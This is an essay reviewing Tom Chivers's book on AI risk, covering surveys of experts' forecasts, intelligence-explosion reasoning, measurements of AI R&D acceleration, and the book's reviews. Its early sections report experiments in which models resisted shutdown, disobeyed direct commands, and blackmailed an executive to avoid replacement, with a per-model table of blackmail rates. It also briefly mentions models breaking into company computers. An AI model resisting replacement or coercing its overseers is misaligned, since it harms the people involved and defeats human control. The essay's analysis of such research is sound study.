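This is good evidence against a survival instinct but not much of an objection to Chivers, whose chess machine never had one. The machine resists shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda found much the same in Gemini. Several readers made this point in the comments. One argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence and had given more weight to explicit instructions. A reply distinguished a narrow form, in which a model protects the task it has just received, from a general form, in which training makes it tend to preserve itself whatever the task. The experiment fits the narrow form and gives no evidence for the general one.

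The two sides disagree about how reassuring this is. If a sentence in plain English can reliably put obedience above the task, developers have a remedy that the chess machine's makers lacked. The sceptical reader replies that developers can't write such a sentence for every unwelcome action that might be useful to a model. Grok 4, the model that resisted most, wasn't among the three that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested. Thorstad stresses that the resistance was largely confined to Grok 4 and that the task involved no significant harm.

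Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, put much more at stake. Its researchers gave 16 models the job of handling email at a fictional company, with an instruction to serve American interests. Each model then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day with a system that shared the new aims. It also learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. The rates come from 100 attempts by each model:

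| Model | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

In a more extreme and more artificial scenario, Fortune (2025) reported, a majority of the models took actions that led to the executive's death.

The researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach, so these rates don't estimate how often such things would happen in an office. Anthropic found that models preferred ethical methods when any were available, and at the time it knew of no such case in real use. The developers have since replaced all these models with newer ones.

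The researchers also varied the models' reasons for misbehaving. With no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, the models behaved well. A conflict over goals was enough to cause misbehaviour even without a threat of replacement, as one would expect from the chess machine. The threat of replacement was also enough by itself, even when the new system had the same priorities and did the job better. That is harder to explain, because a machine that cared only about its task would step aside, like the chess machine in the last row of the earlier table. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the misbehaviour came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests or distrust of the emails, but suspected a mixture.

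Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation here than in the maths experiment, because models often disobeyed direct commands not to do such things. They also don't seem to have been just playing along with a story. When the researchers asked Claude to decide before acting whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real.

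## How soon, how fast and how likely: the book's forecasts

An AI that resists being switched off threatens humanity only if it is clever enough to succeed. Chivers takes his forecasts of when such an AI might arrive, and how likely catastrophe is, from surveys of AI researchers. In The Irish Times he writes that the median answer is a 90% chance of superintelligent AI by 2075, and that researchers on average gave about a 15 to 20% chance of "existential catastrophe". He doesn't name the surveys, but both figures match those in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*, so Chivers may have first seen them when he reviewed that book.

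### Who answered, and what they said

Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "human-level" because it annoyed some researchers. They asked instead about a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This is a lower bar than AGI, which would have to do every mental task a human can.

They asked respondents for the years by which such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, provided nothing badly disrupted science. They then asked respondents to assume that the machine would exist one day and estimate how likely it was that something far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years, and within 30. Finally, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

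The questions went to four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. In the table, the dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the chances of catastrophe are means.

| Group | Replies | 50% likely by | 90% likely by | Superintelligence within 30 years after that | Existential catastrophe |
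| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

Only 31% replied, and the group most likely to reply was the one recruited at a conference about AGI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. The objection hardly affects Chivers's date, because the most cited authors' date for a 90% chance was only five years earlier than the whole sample's. It matters a great deal for the risk estimate, because the AGI group supplied 42% of the replies and its figure for catastrophe was three times that of the most cited authors.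 Without the AGI group, the average falls from 18% to roughly 12%.

People who think the subject is silly may also have ignored the email. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for 40 years, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. Two came from highly cited authors, who expected the machine sooner than their group's average. That is mildly reassuring about the dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

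The date of 2075 is also a little too early for the whole sample. Müller and Bostrom calculated the median for the 90% question without the 28 people who ticked "never". If we count those people as later than any date, the middle respondent is about 60% of the way up the list of those who named a year, somewhere after 2075.

### Two kinds of machine and one date

In The Irish Times, Chivers gives 2075 as the date for superintelligence, but the respondents gave it for a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. Mak's review of the book gives the same date for "human-level intelligence", so the book probably has it right. Chivers probably introduced the error when he condensed his material for the newspaper, as with the sorting program and the deleted files.

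One can roughly work out what he should have written. The group's medians put a 50% chance on the human-level machine by 2040 and a 75% chance on superintelligence within the following 30 years:

$$0.5 \times 0.75 \approx 0.38$$

So the chance of superintelligence by 2075 is at least about 38%. It must be below 90%, because a human-level machine has to come first. Multiplying one group median by another isn't strictly valid, but it is enough to show that 90% is too high. Chivers's broader claim, that most researchers expect superintelligence in his children's lifetime, is better supported. The same calculation from 2075 gives a chance of at least 68% by 2105, when a child born in 2015 would be 90.

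### From 18% to 18% of respondents

Mak made a different mistake with the other figure, writing that 18% of the respondents believe human extinction will follow the arrival of human-level AI. In fact, 18% is the average of the probabilities they gave.

Müller and Bostrom's paper gives only averages for this question, so it doesn't show how many people thought catastrophe likely. If 100 researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, the average would be 18%, but none of them would believe it will happen. The average would also be 18% if 18 of them were certain of catastrophe and the other 82 were certain there wouldn't be one, and then Mak's sentence would be true. Chivers describes the number correctly in The Irish Times, so the mistake is probably Mak's.

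Both writers also took "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. Chivers glosses it as "everyone dead", although the definition he gave Leslie also covers humanity surviving for ever in a terrible state. The questionnaire didn't define the term, and some respondents may have had that outcome in mind.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers, and asked some of them how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The mean is close to Müller and Bostrom's, but a minority with much higher estimates pulled it well above the median. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the statistic that Mak seems to have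 wanted, which is that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as serious as extinction.

The Harvard event in the first of those papers shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked. Before the event, its audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, much as Müller and Bostrom's largest group had chosen to attend a conference on AGI. The paper also attributes the gap to differences in wording and answer format, and to the two or more years of progress between the surveys.

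Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, a few months after Chivers's book came out, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Their definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it required the machine to do almost every human task. Among the few who had also answered an earlier survey, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could easily be due to chance. By 2023, the date given by Grace and colleagues' respondents had moved earlier, to 2047.

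### The comparison with the roads

Chivers ends his article by arguing that even if the researchers' figure of 15 to 20% is ten times too high, there would still be a 1 or 2% chance of an AI catastrophe in his children's lifetime. He puts their chance of dying in a road accident at about 0.5%, and says he spends an awful lot of time worrying about that.

His road figure is somewhat high. The Department for Transport counted 1,784 road deaths in Great Britain in 2018, when about 600,000 people died there from all causes:

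$$\frac{1{,}784}{600{,}000} \approx 0.3\%$$

If roads stay about as safe as they were, this is also a fair estimate of a British child's lifetime risk. The error works against Chivers, since a smaller road risk makes the AI risk look worse beside it. The choice of survey figure matters more:

| Starting estimate | Divided by ten | Compared with a 0.3% road risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone (mean) | 1.8% | 6 times |
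| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors (mean) | 0.8% | 2.7 times |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek association (mean) | 0.6% | 2 times |
| 2023 survey (mean) | 1.6% | 5.4 times |
| 2023 survey (median) | 0.5% | 1.7 times |

The AI risk is higher in every row, so the argument doesn't depend on the enthusiasts at the AGI conferences. This strengthens the argument, though a newspaper reader couldn't have known it.

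Chivers also presents the 18% as a risk within his children's lifetime, but Müller and Bostrom asked about the effect "in the long run" and told respondents to assume that the machine would exist at some point. The assumption makes little difference, because the respondents thought the machine very likely to arrive by 2075 anyway. The lack of a deadline could make a big difference, because someone who expected a catastrophe in 2200 would have added to the 18%, even though Chivers's children would not live to see it.

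The factor of ten, though it sounds generous, is also arbitrary. A factor of 100 would put the risk at 0.18%, below the road risk, and the surveys give no basis for choosing a factor. The road figure comes from counting deaths each year, but the 18% is only an average of opinions, because nobody can count AI catastrophes. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception" and weren't offering well-founded predictions. The experts could equally be wrong in the other direction, as Yudkowsky thinks they are.

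I don't think this ruins the comparison. Chivers uses it to show that an unlikely risk can still deserve attention, which parents already accept about roads. His argument requires a chance of catastrophe of around 1%, and anyone who wants to dismiss it has to explain why the chance should be far lower than most researchers guess.

### Pascal's mugging and the malaria nets

Chivers has had doubts about where this kind of arithmetic leads. Asked in a later interview whether existential risk is the biggest problem facing humanity, he said the maths is legitimate if you follow it through. So many people could live in the future that even slightly reducing the chance of extinction outweighs almost anything else you could do. But he added that he always remembers Pascal's mugging.

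In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times the money in it. You refuse, so he offers a billion times, and then a trillion. If the promised multiple is $k$ and you think there is a probability $p$ that he will keep his word, handing over the wallet is a good bet on average whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{k}$$

The mugger can make $k$ as large as he likes, so however little you trust him, he can name a sum that makes the bet look good, unless your trust falls as fast as his promises grow. Chivers thinks this is obviously silly, and sometimes wonders whether the case for funding AI safety research relies on the same reasoning. He gives his own money to GiveWell, which recommends charities on evidence of how much good they do, and is happy for it to go to malaria and deworming programmes. He said his donation can make a difference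 to that work, but wouldn't to a large research institute.

A reader commented below the interview that Chivers was misusing the term "Pascal's mugging", which concerns probabilities of less than about one in a trillion. The reader suggested that his real worry was about "cause robustness" (whether the case for a cause would survive a few mistaken assumptions) or "conjunctive arguments" (whether the case needs many separate claims to all be true).

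The reader is right about the size of the risk. Chivers's own 1% is ten billion times one in a trillion. One might defend him by saying that the relevant probability is the chance that his donation prevents the catastrophe, which is far smaller. But it isn't small enough either. Suppose, purely for illustration, that £100 million of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, and Chivers gives £1,000 of it:

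$$0.01 \times \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-7}$$

That is a one in ten million chance, still 100,000 times too large to count as a Pascal's mugging. Multiplied by eight billion people, it comes to an expected 800 lives, not counting anyone not yet born, and no malaria charity could promise anything close to that for £1,000.

Chivers's choice to buy nets is hard to justify unless he doubts those inputs. Nobody knows whether £100 million of research would lower the risk by a percentage point, do nothing, or accidentally speed up the dangerous technology, but there is good evidence that nets save lives. This is the reader's point about robustness, and it justifies Chivers's donations better than the reason he gave.

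### The intelligence explosion

Chivers argues that there may be little time to react once human-level AI exists. The idea is much older than the Rationalists. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing's, pointed out that designing machines takes intelligence, so an "ultraintelligent machine" could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chivers adds Bostrom's view that the jump from below human ability to far above it might take hours or days.

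Whether there is an explosion depends on how long each step takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first AI needs a time $T$ to design its successor, and each later generation takes $r$ times as long as the last. If $r$ is less than 1, the total time for any number of generations never exceeds

$$T(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

If $T$ is one year and $r$ is one half, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years, though the machines would hit some physical limit first. If $r$ is 1, a new generation arrives every year and there is no intelligence explosion. If $r$ is above 1, progress slows down.

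Good's argument gives a reason for $r$ to be small, which is that a cleverer designer works faster. But the next improvement may also be harder to find. If each generation works $s$ times as fast as the last and faces a problem needing $h$ times as much work, then

$$r = \frac{h}{s}$$

An AI twice as fast as its predecessor still takes longer to build its successor if the job is three times as big. Some of the work may not speed up at all, since thinking faster doesn't make a factory deliver chips sooner. Good's reasoning shows that an explosion is possible, but we would have to measure $h$ and $s$ to know whether it will happen.

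Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents didn't expect a sudden jump to superintelligence. They gave a median 10% chance that it would arrive within two years of human-level AI, and the most cited authors gave 5%. Chivers uses the survey for his dates but leaves these estimates out of the article, where they would have tempered Bostrom's timescale of hours or days.

Mak's account of the book illustrates rapid improvement with AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's original AlphaGo took about a year to go from amateur standard to beating the world's best player, and AlphaGo Zero did it within days of being switched on. The range between a decent amateur and the best human can therefore be quite narrow for a machine, and someone waiting for a long period of roughly human ability as a warning might never see one.

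AlphaGo Zero isn't an example of Good's process, however. It learned by playing against itself, using a method that DeepMind's engineers had designed, and it had no part in improving that method or building its successor. Its skill at Go doesn't help anyone build a better machine. Good's argument depends on an AI that is skilled at AI research, and Chivers had no example of one in 2019.

### The other machines

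McCluskey found that the book barely says why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one. A fast explosion would also help to explain this. According to *Book review*, the Rationalists who expect one AI to pull decisively ahead think it would do so after passing some threshold, such as human-level ability.

Speed matters because a lead in time becomes a bigger lead in ability when ability grows faster. Suppose one AI is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, and a few rivals together might hold it back. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable:

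$$2^{6/12} \approx 1.4 \qquad 2^{6/1} = 64$$

McCluskey thinks one AI might win even without an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't say how. A modest lead might be enough if the leading AI used it to sabotage the others. The rival AIs would also need some reason to protect people. If they had all been trained with the same flawed methods, they might be just as indifferent to people, and stop the bad one only to take the resources themselves. Christiano, in the argument about atoms, thought wars between AI systems were one of the most likely ways for people to die in large numbers.

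Chivers reports that Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, would like treaties requiring companies to submit any AGI design to outside scrutiny before switching it on. McCluskey replies in his review that Karnofsky is imagining a handful of big launches, like the first moon landing. Judging from the history of software, McCluskey expects hundreds of serious attempts, and perhaps millions of occasions when a developer turns on a system and hopes it will be an AGI. So many attempts would make scrutiny harder, but also make it less obvious that one system would be far ahead of the rest.

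A lay reader is quite likely to ask whether rival machines could protect us from a dangerous one, since people commonly seek allies against a dangerous person or country. Chivers needed a chapter on this question more than he needed some of his chapters on biases.

### The pace in 2026

AI now does some of the work of AI research, so people have begun to measure the process that Good described. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research, and that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure. The evaluations concern AI research, so they provide little evidence about the wide range of jobs in Müller and Bostrom's definition.

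The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

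Anthropic now makes in six months the progress that used to take it a year, which is one step toward the explosion in Good's argument. An actual explosion would require that time to keep shrinking, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. This summary leaves out the words "on well-defined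 tasks", so it sounds much broader than what METR measured.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger close to the Rationalists, took the assessment as very bad news. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it comes that quickly it will probably go badly and may well kill everyone. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. METR was calmer about existing systems. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

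By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. These findings are compatible because faster work on some components soon leaves the rest as the bottleneck.

The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the phrase for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. AI can do a lot of that without making the whole process much faster, which resolves the apparent contradiction. Good had in mind a machine that designs its successor by itself, and neither Google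 nor METR has reported one.

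## What the reviewers said

Most reviewers of *The AI Does Not Hate You* in 2019 liked it, but they disagreed about which part was worth reading. Some who wanted to read about AI found the chapters on the Rationalists a distraction. Reviewers who had followed the argument about AI risk for years already knew the material in the AI chapters, and several of them enjoyed the history of the Rationalist community more.

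### The press

Mak reviewed the book for Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service, in June 2019, the month it came out. Mak called it "fascinating" and praised the research, especially the interviews with leading Rationalists, but complained that the book "meanders into bizarre discussions", including a whole chapter on whether the Rationalists are a sex cult and others on their schisms and their views on feminism. Mak also found it "frustratingly light on what exactly is being done" about the danger, though Mak allowed that the answer in 2019 was probably "not much".

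The second complaint is more serious. Readers told that Chivers's children may not die of old age will want to know what anyone can do about it. He deals with that question in the book's last 22 pages, which also cover his own feelings.

Poole's review in The Spectator of 26 October 2019, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, called the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled". The review also covered *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, the textbook author whose warning about neglected variables Soares had quoted. Poole found Russell's book "more nutritiously reasoned" and more orderly. The full review, which The Spectator Australia also ran, gives Chivers one paragraph and a quotation near the end, and Russell most of the rest.

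Much of that space goes to Russell's proposed remedy, which is to avoid giving the machine a fixed goal. It would start out unsure what people want and learn this by watching what they choose. A broom built this way wouldn't know whether Mickey minds a wet floor, so it would have a reason to find out before pouring. The book Poole preferred therefore contains the kind of thing Mak found missing from Chivers's. The comparison is a little unfair to Chivers, since Russell was describing his own proposal and Chivers was reporting on a field that had few proposals.

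In India's Business Standard that August, Balakrishnan's *Saving the world from AI?* recommended the book to anyone who wakes in the night worrying about "red-eyed robot humanoids" enslaving people. Chivers asks his readers to forget that picture, and Balakrishnan may have meant that the book would cure them of it. He also said the book had made him aware of how many well-funded institutions work in this area.

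Church Times printed an extract and, on 26 July 2019, built its leading article around the book. The article shows what an editor with no special interest in AI took from Chivers, though it isn't a review. The writer quoted the title sentence in full, because the first half "sounds reassuring", and used the *Fantasia* brooms to show what can happen when programmers overlook a single possibility. The writer also worried about satnavs making drivers simpler and pupils downloading computer-generated essays. The worry about essays seemed fairly remote in 2019, but schools were dealing with the problem within four years.

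### Jacket quotations and a best-books list

The Times, the Times Literary Supplement (TLS) and The Big Issue also praised the book, but only extracts chosen by the publisher are freely available. On the publisher's page, The Big Issue is quoted as saying "Excellent" and The Times as saying "An intellectual history of our times". Another page from the same publishing group prints the Times quotation twice, once in the same form and once as "...[an] intellectual history of our times". The dots and square brackets show that someone cut the start of the sentence and added "an". The reviewer could have called it a "gripping" or a "patchy" intellectual history, and readers can't tell which from the extract.

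The TLS extract is longer but has two gaps. The reviewer calls the book "informative" and one scene "resonant", and says Chivers writes "movingly" about his fears for the future. But the reviewer also says Chivers "follows a formula" pioneered in the 1990s by people covering Silicon Valley for *Wired*, which is faint praise at best. One of the gaps comes just before this remark.

An extract on a book jacket shows that a newspaper printed those words. It can't show what the reviewer thought overall, because publishers leave out the complaints. Quoting the complete reviews just as selectively shows how much this matters. The table includes a hostile review by Tom H., who hesitated between one star and two. He posted it on Goodreads' *The Rationalists* (2019), a page of readers' reviews that lists the book under a different title.

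| Reviewer | Words a publisher could use | Words a publisher would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mak | "fascinating new book" | "frustratingly light on what exactly is being done" |
| Poole | "pleasantly journalistic" | "if rather dishevelled" |
| Tom H. | "I enjoyed the last couple of chapters" | "half science reporting, half fan letter" |

The publisher also prints praise from other authors, including the mathematician Hannah Fry and the journalist Jon Ronson. Such people usually write at a publisher's invitation, so their praise is weak evidence of how the book would strike an ordinary reader. The most interesting endorsement is from Raia Hadsell, then a research director at DeepMind, who wrote "Brilliant", because DeepMind was trying to build the sort of machine that Chivers worries about.

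The Times included the book in its end-of-year list, which is better evidence than an extract because the newspaper made the selection. Chivers's agency, Janklow & Nesbit, announced this under the headline *Tom Chivers in Sunday Times Best Books of the Year*, but the text below it credits The Times. An author note on the bookselling site AbeBooks also lists it as one of "the Times's science books of 2019". The agency quotes the newspaper's summary, "The AI does not hate you; you are irrelevant to it", which suggests that the entry's writer understood the title.

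The same author note lists several prizes, including the Royal Statistical Society's 2018 award for statistical excellence in journalism. Chivers won them all for his journalism in 2017 and 2018, before the book came out.

### Did the explanation work?

The most useful review of the book as an explanation of AI risk came from Ostap, a Goodreads reader who disagreed with it. Before reading it, he had thought the Rationalists were afraid that an AI would become conscious, acquire free will and revolt. He learned from Chivers that they fear an AI that follows its instructions to the letter when there is a mistake in its goal. In his January 2022 review, Ostap called this a major correction, but he found the real worry even more far-fetched than the one he had imagined. He gave the book four stars.

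An explanation can succeed without persuading, as long as the reader understands the argument they reject. By that standard Chivers succeeded with Ostap. He doesn't seem to have changed many minds about the size of the risk. Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, was already worried about it and said the book hadn't changed his view on any topic. Andrii Zakharov, another Goodreads reader who already knew the ideas, said much the same, and thought the weak part was the story of how Chivers came to take the risk seriously.

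Most reviewers who knew the field were pleasantly surprised by Chivers's accuracy. McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog on 24 October 2019, normally avoids books by science writers because he expects good stories and shallow understanding. He found that Chivers came "very close to covering" every claim of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's that a layperson could follow, apart from the question of rival AIs. He often thought a passage was close but not quite right, and he mostly blamed the Rationalists for either not having found a way to explain the idea to a broad audience or being confused about it themselves.

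McCluskey calls it a bit misleading for Chivers to describe Yudkowsky and the Rationalists as "thoroughgoing utilitarians". A utilitarian thinks the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everybody equally. According to McCluskey, leading Rationalists are mostly consequentialists, who judge actions by their results but may care about results other than wellbeing. They also tend to allow that their moral theory might be wrong. They do like utilitarian-style calculations, which probably explains the label.

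The mistake could lead a reader who dislikes utilitarianism to conclude that the whole argument for worrying about AI depends on it and can be ignored. Almost every moral theory objects to a machine that kills everyone. Utilitarian reasoning is needed mainly for the further claim that preventing this should come before nearly every other good cause.

Aaronson called the book "a triumph" and praised Chivers for making sure he could repeat a complicated argument correctly before attacking it. Aaronson had a reason to like the book, since it defends him in the row over feminism. But he had heard of Rationalists giving copies to their relatives to explain how they had chosen to spend their lives, and Dan Elton, who goes to LessWrong meetups, wrote on Goodreads that he was thinking of doing the same. They would hardly do this if they thought the book misrepresented them, though they also had few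 other books to give. Chris Leong, another reviewer from inside the community, wrote that the book filled a gap in the market, and that he usually sent beginners to a two-part post on the blog Wait But Why.

The insiders had reservations too. A Goodreads reviewer called Gavin, who recommended the book to anyone, thought that readers can only half understand the subject without some maths. He pointed out that in a reinforcement learning program, the part that searches for good actions is separate from the part that awards the score, and either can vary without the other. He said that one of the key premises, presumably the orthogonality thesis, is very easy to understand once you have seen this.

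A one-page diagram of such a program might have helped, but it would also have made the matter look more settled than it is, because a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue its score.

Gavin and Tom H. had almost opposite opinions of the Rationalists, but both were unhappy with how the book handles criticism. Gavin thought that several of the sceptics Chivers interviewed made obviously poor arguments and that better critics were available. Tom H. suspected that Chivers had found most of the objections in the Rationalists' own writings, which answer each one. Since one reviewer admires the Rationalists and the other opposes them, their similar complaints probably have some merit. A lay reader has no way of knowing that stronger objections exist, and so may overestimate how strong the case is.

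The explanation clearly failed on one point, the survey figure for catastrophe. Mak, Gavin and the Church Times leader writer all took it as the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe, when it is the average of the probabilities the researchers gave. Since all three made the same mistake, the book's wording may be partly to blame.

### The chapters on the Rationalists

Mak treated the community's quarrels as diversions from the subject. Ostap had also expected a book about AI, and took off a star because part of it retells *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's best-seller about biases. An angrier reader on Goodreads wrote in July 2020, "Whatever this book is about, it isn't about AI." The publisher had described it as a book about AI risk that was "more importantly" about a community, but the title and the paperclips led people to expect a book mainly about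 AI.

Even insiders often learned something from the book. Wood, who has also written about the future of AI, estimated that he already knew about 50% of it well, that 30% filled gaps in his knowledge and that 20% was pretty new to him. Aaronson hadn't known much about the community's origins in the 1990s. Elton hadn't heard of SL4, an early email list where many now prominent people worked out their ideas, and didn't know that people were already arguing about keeping an AI in a box in 2002. Julia Wise also learned some early history, and thought Chivers had captured the feel of the community "surprisingly well".

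So the history was most useful to the people who least needed the explanation. Tom H. wrote harshly that anyone who has spent time on LessWrong will find nothing new in these chapters, and that anyone who hasn't is unlikely to care enough to read half a book about the people there. The insiders' reviews show that he was wrong about LessWrong readers, but Mak's impatience suggests that he was partly right about outsiders. Ostap, however, was an outsider who thought the portrait of the Rationalists was the best part of the book, though it lowered his opinion of them because he had imagined they were cleverer.

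The insiders disputed details of the portrait. Gavin thought it gave Yudkowsky too much attention and others too little, including Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Zakharov thought Chivers had lumped effective altruists together with Rationalists. In Zakharov's experience, typical members of the two groups are very different. Elton wished Chivers had gone to some parties.

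They also disagreed about a criticism the economist Robin Hanson made to Chivers, that the Rationalists are the sort of people who insist on rebuilding everything from scratch. Elton thought this the strongest criticism in the book. McCluskey accepted it as a partial explanation for the failure of two Rationalist start-ups but not for the decline of LessWrong, which had mostly copied existing sites such as Reddit. This dispute is a good sign for a journalist, because the insiders recognised the people he described and were arguing about how to interpret them.

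### Short chapters and one scene near the end

Almost everyone found the book easy to read. Wood had often clicked on LessWrong essays, found them interesting and given up long before the punchline because they were "Oh-so-long". He liked Chivers's "digestible short chunks" and the sense of momentum. Gavin read the book in an hour. Its 429 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.8 stars out of five, and only 35 are below three.

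Poole's word "dishevelled" is consistent with this. The book has 42 chapters in 260 pages, so a reader can finish any one of them easily and still lose track of how they fit together, particularly in the middle, where more than a hundred pages pass without discussing AI. Wood, who already knew how the topics were connected, was unlikely to have that problem.

Reviewers most often praised a passage near the end, in which Chivers is talking to the head of the Center for Applied Rationality. He tries an exercise called internal double crux, in which a person argues both sides of a conflict between two of their own beliefs. He can imagine his children living through climate change, in a world with different coastlines but with jobs and lives a bit like his own, but he can't imagine their lives after AGI, so he couldn't give them any advice. He says "I'm scared for my children" and finds that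 he is crying.

The TLS reviewer called this exercise a resonant moment, Gavin thought it showed the emotional power of the technique, and the Church Times leader mentions the tears. Even Tom H. said he would gladly read a whole book about a person forcing himself to accept uncomfortable truths. McCluskey thought the description "really great" but estimated that it covered about 3% of what the Center teaches. He also noted that Chivers ends his seven chapters on biases by warning that knowing about biases can make you more biased, but offers no remedy and doesn't seem to realise that exercises like this one are the Rationalists' attempt at one.

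The book left readers in different moods. On the jacket, the political journalist Ian Dunt compares it to a self-help guide for people who have watched *Terminator* too often, and says it made him feel "for whole minutes at a time" that things might be all right. The Church Times writer found parts of it chilling. Wood told his readers that finishing it more worried than before would be no bad thing. Either response is compatible with Chivers's own view that disaster is unlikely but probable enough to take seriously.

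The title may have misled people who never opened the book. Crowley, the Google engineer who made the remark about Chivers's children, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that "loads" of people saw the title and assumed the book was about how good AI is. He still much preferred the original title to the new one.

### Poole's doubts, seven years later

Poole began his review by underrating the AI of 2019. He wrote that the state of the art was "just about being better than humans at playing chess", or about as good as people at analysing some medical scans. But a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol at Go three years before the review. His description is badly out of date now that language models write software and do some of the work of AI research.

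Poole's second doubt, that much so-called AI depended on hidden human labour, has lasted better. In the Literary Review, Hornyak discusses *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a book by three researchers who study working conditions in the industry, and says it is meant to cure readers of the fantasy that we are living in an AI golden age. In 2019 Poole could also use the hidden workers as a reason to think that the machines themselves couldn't do much. People still label data and correct models' answers, often for low pay, which is a reason to worry about them. But nobody is secretly writing the code when a model produces a working program, so the hidden labour is no longer a reason to doubt what the machines can do.

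Poole also made fun of a robot at Berkeley that had been folding towels since 2011. Robots are a poor guide to this danger, because an AI system without a body can still do damage through a network, as the models that broke into real companies' computers in 2026 did. He also repeated Russell's guess that real AI might be about 80 years away, or roughly 2100, which is about half a century later than the date by which respondents to Grace's 2023 survey gave it even odds.

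Faster progress in AI doesn't affect Poole's main criticism, which was that Chivers had told the story untidily and Russell had told it better. Poole already took the risk seriously in spite of his doubts, comparing it to an asteroid strike, which is unlikely but could wipe us out. One of the AI researchers in Chivers's book says that the idea of an intelligent thing destroying the world is silly. In response, Poole told readers to look out of the window at what the only intelligent species we know of is doing to it.

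## Sympathy for the subjects as a strength and a weakness

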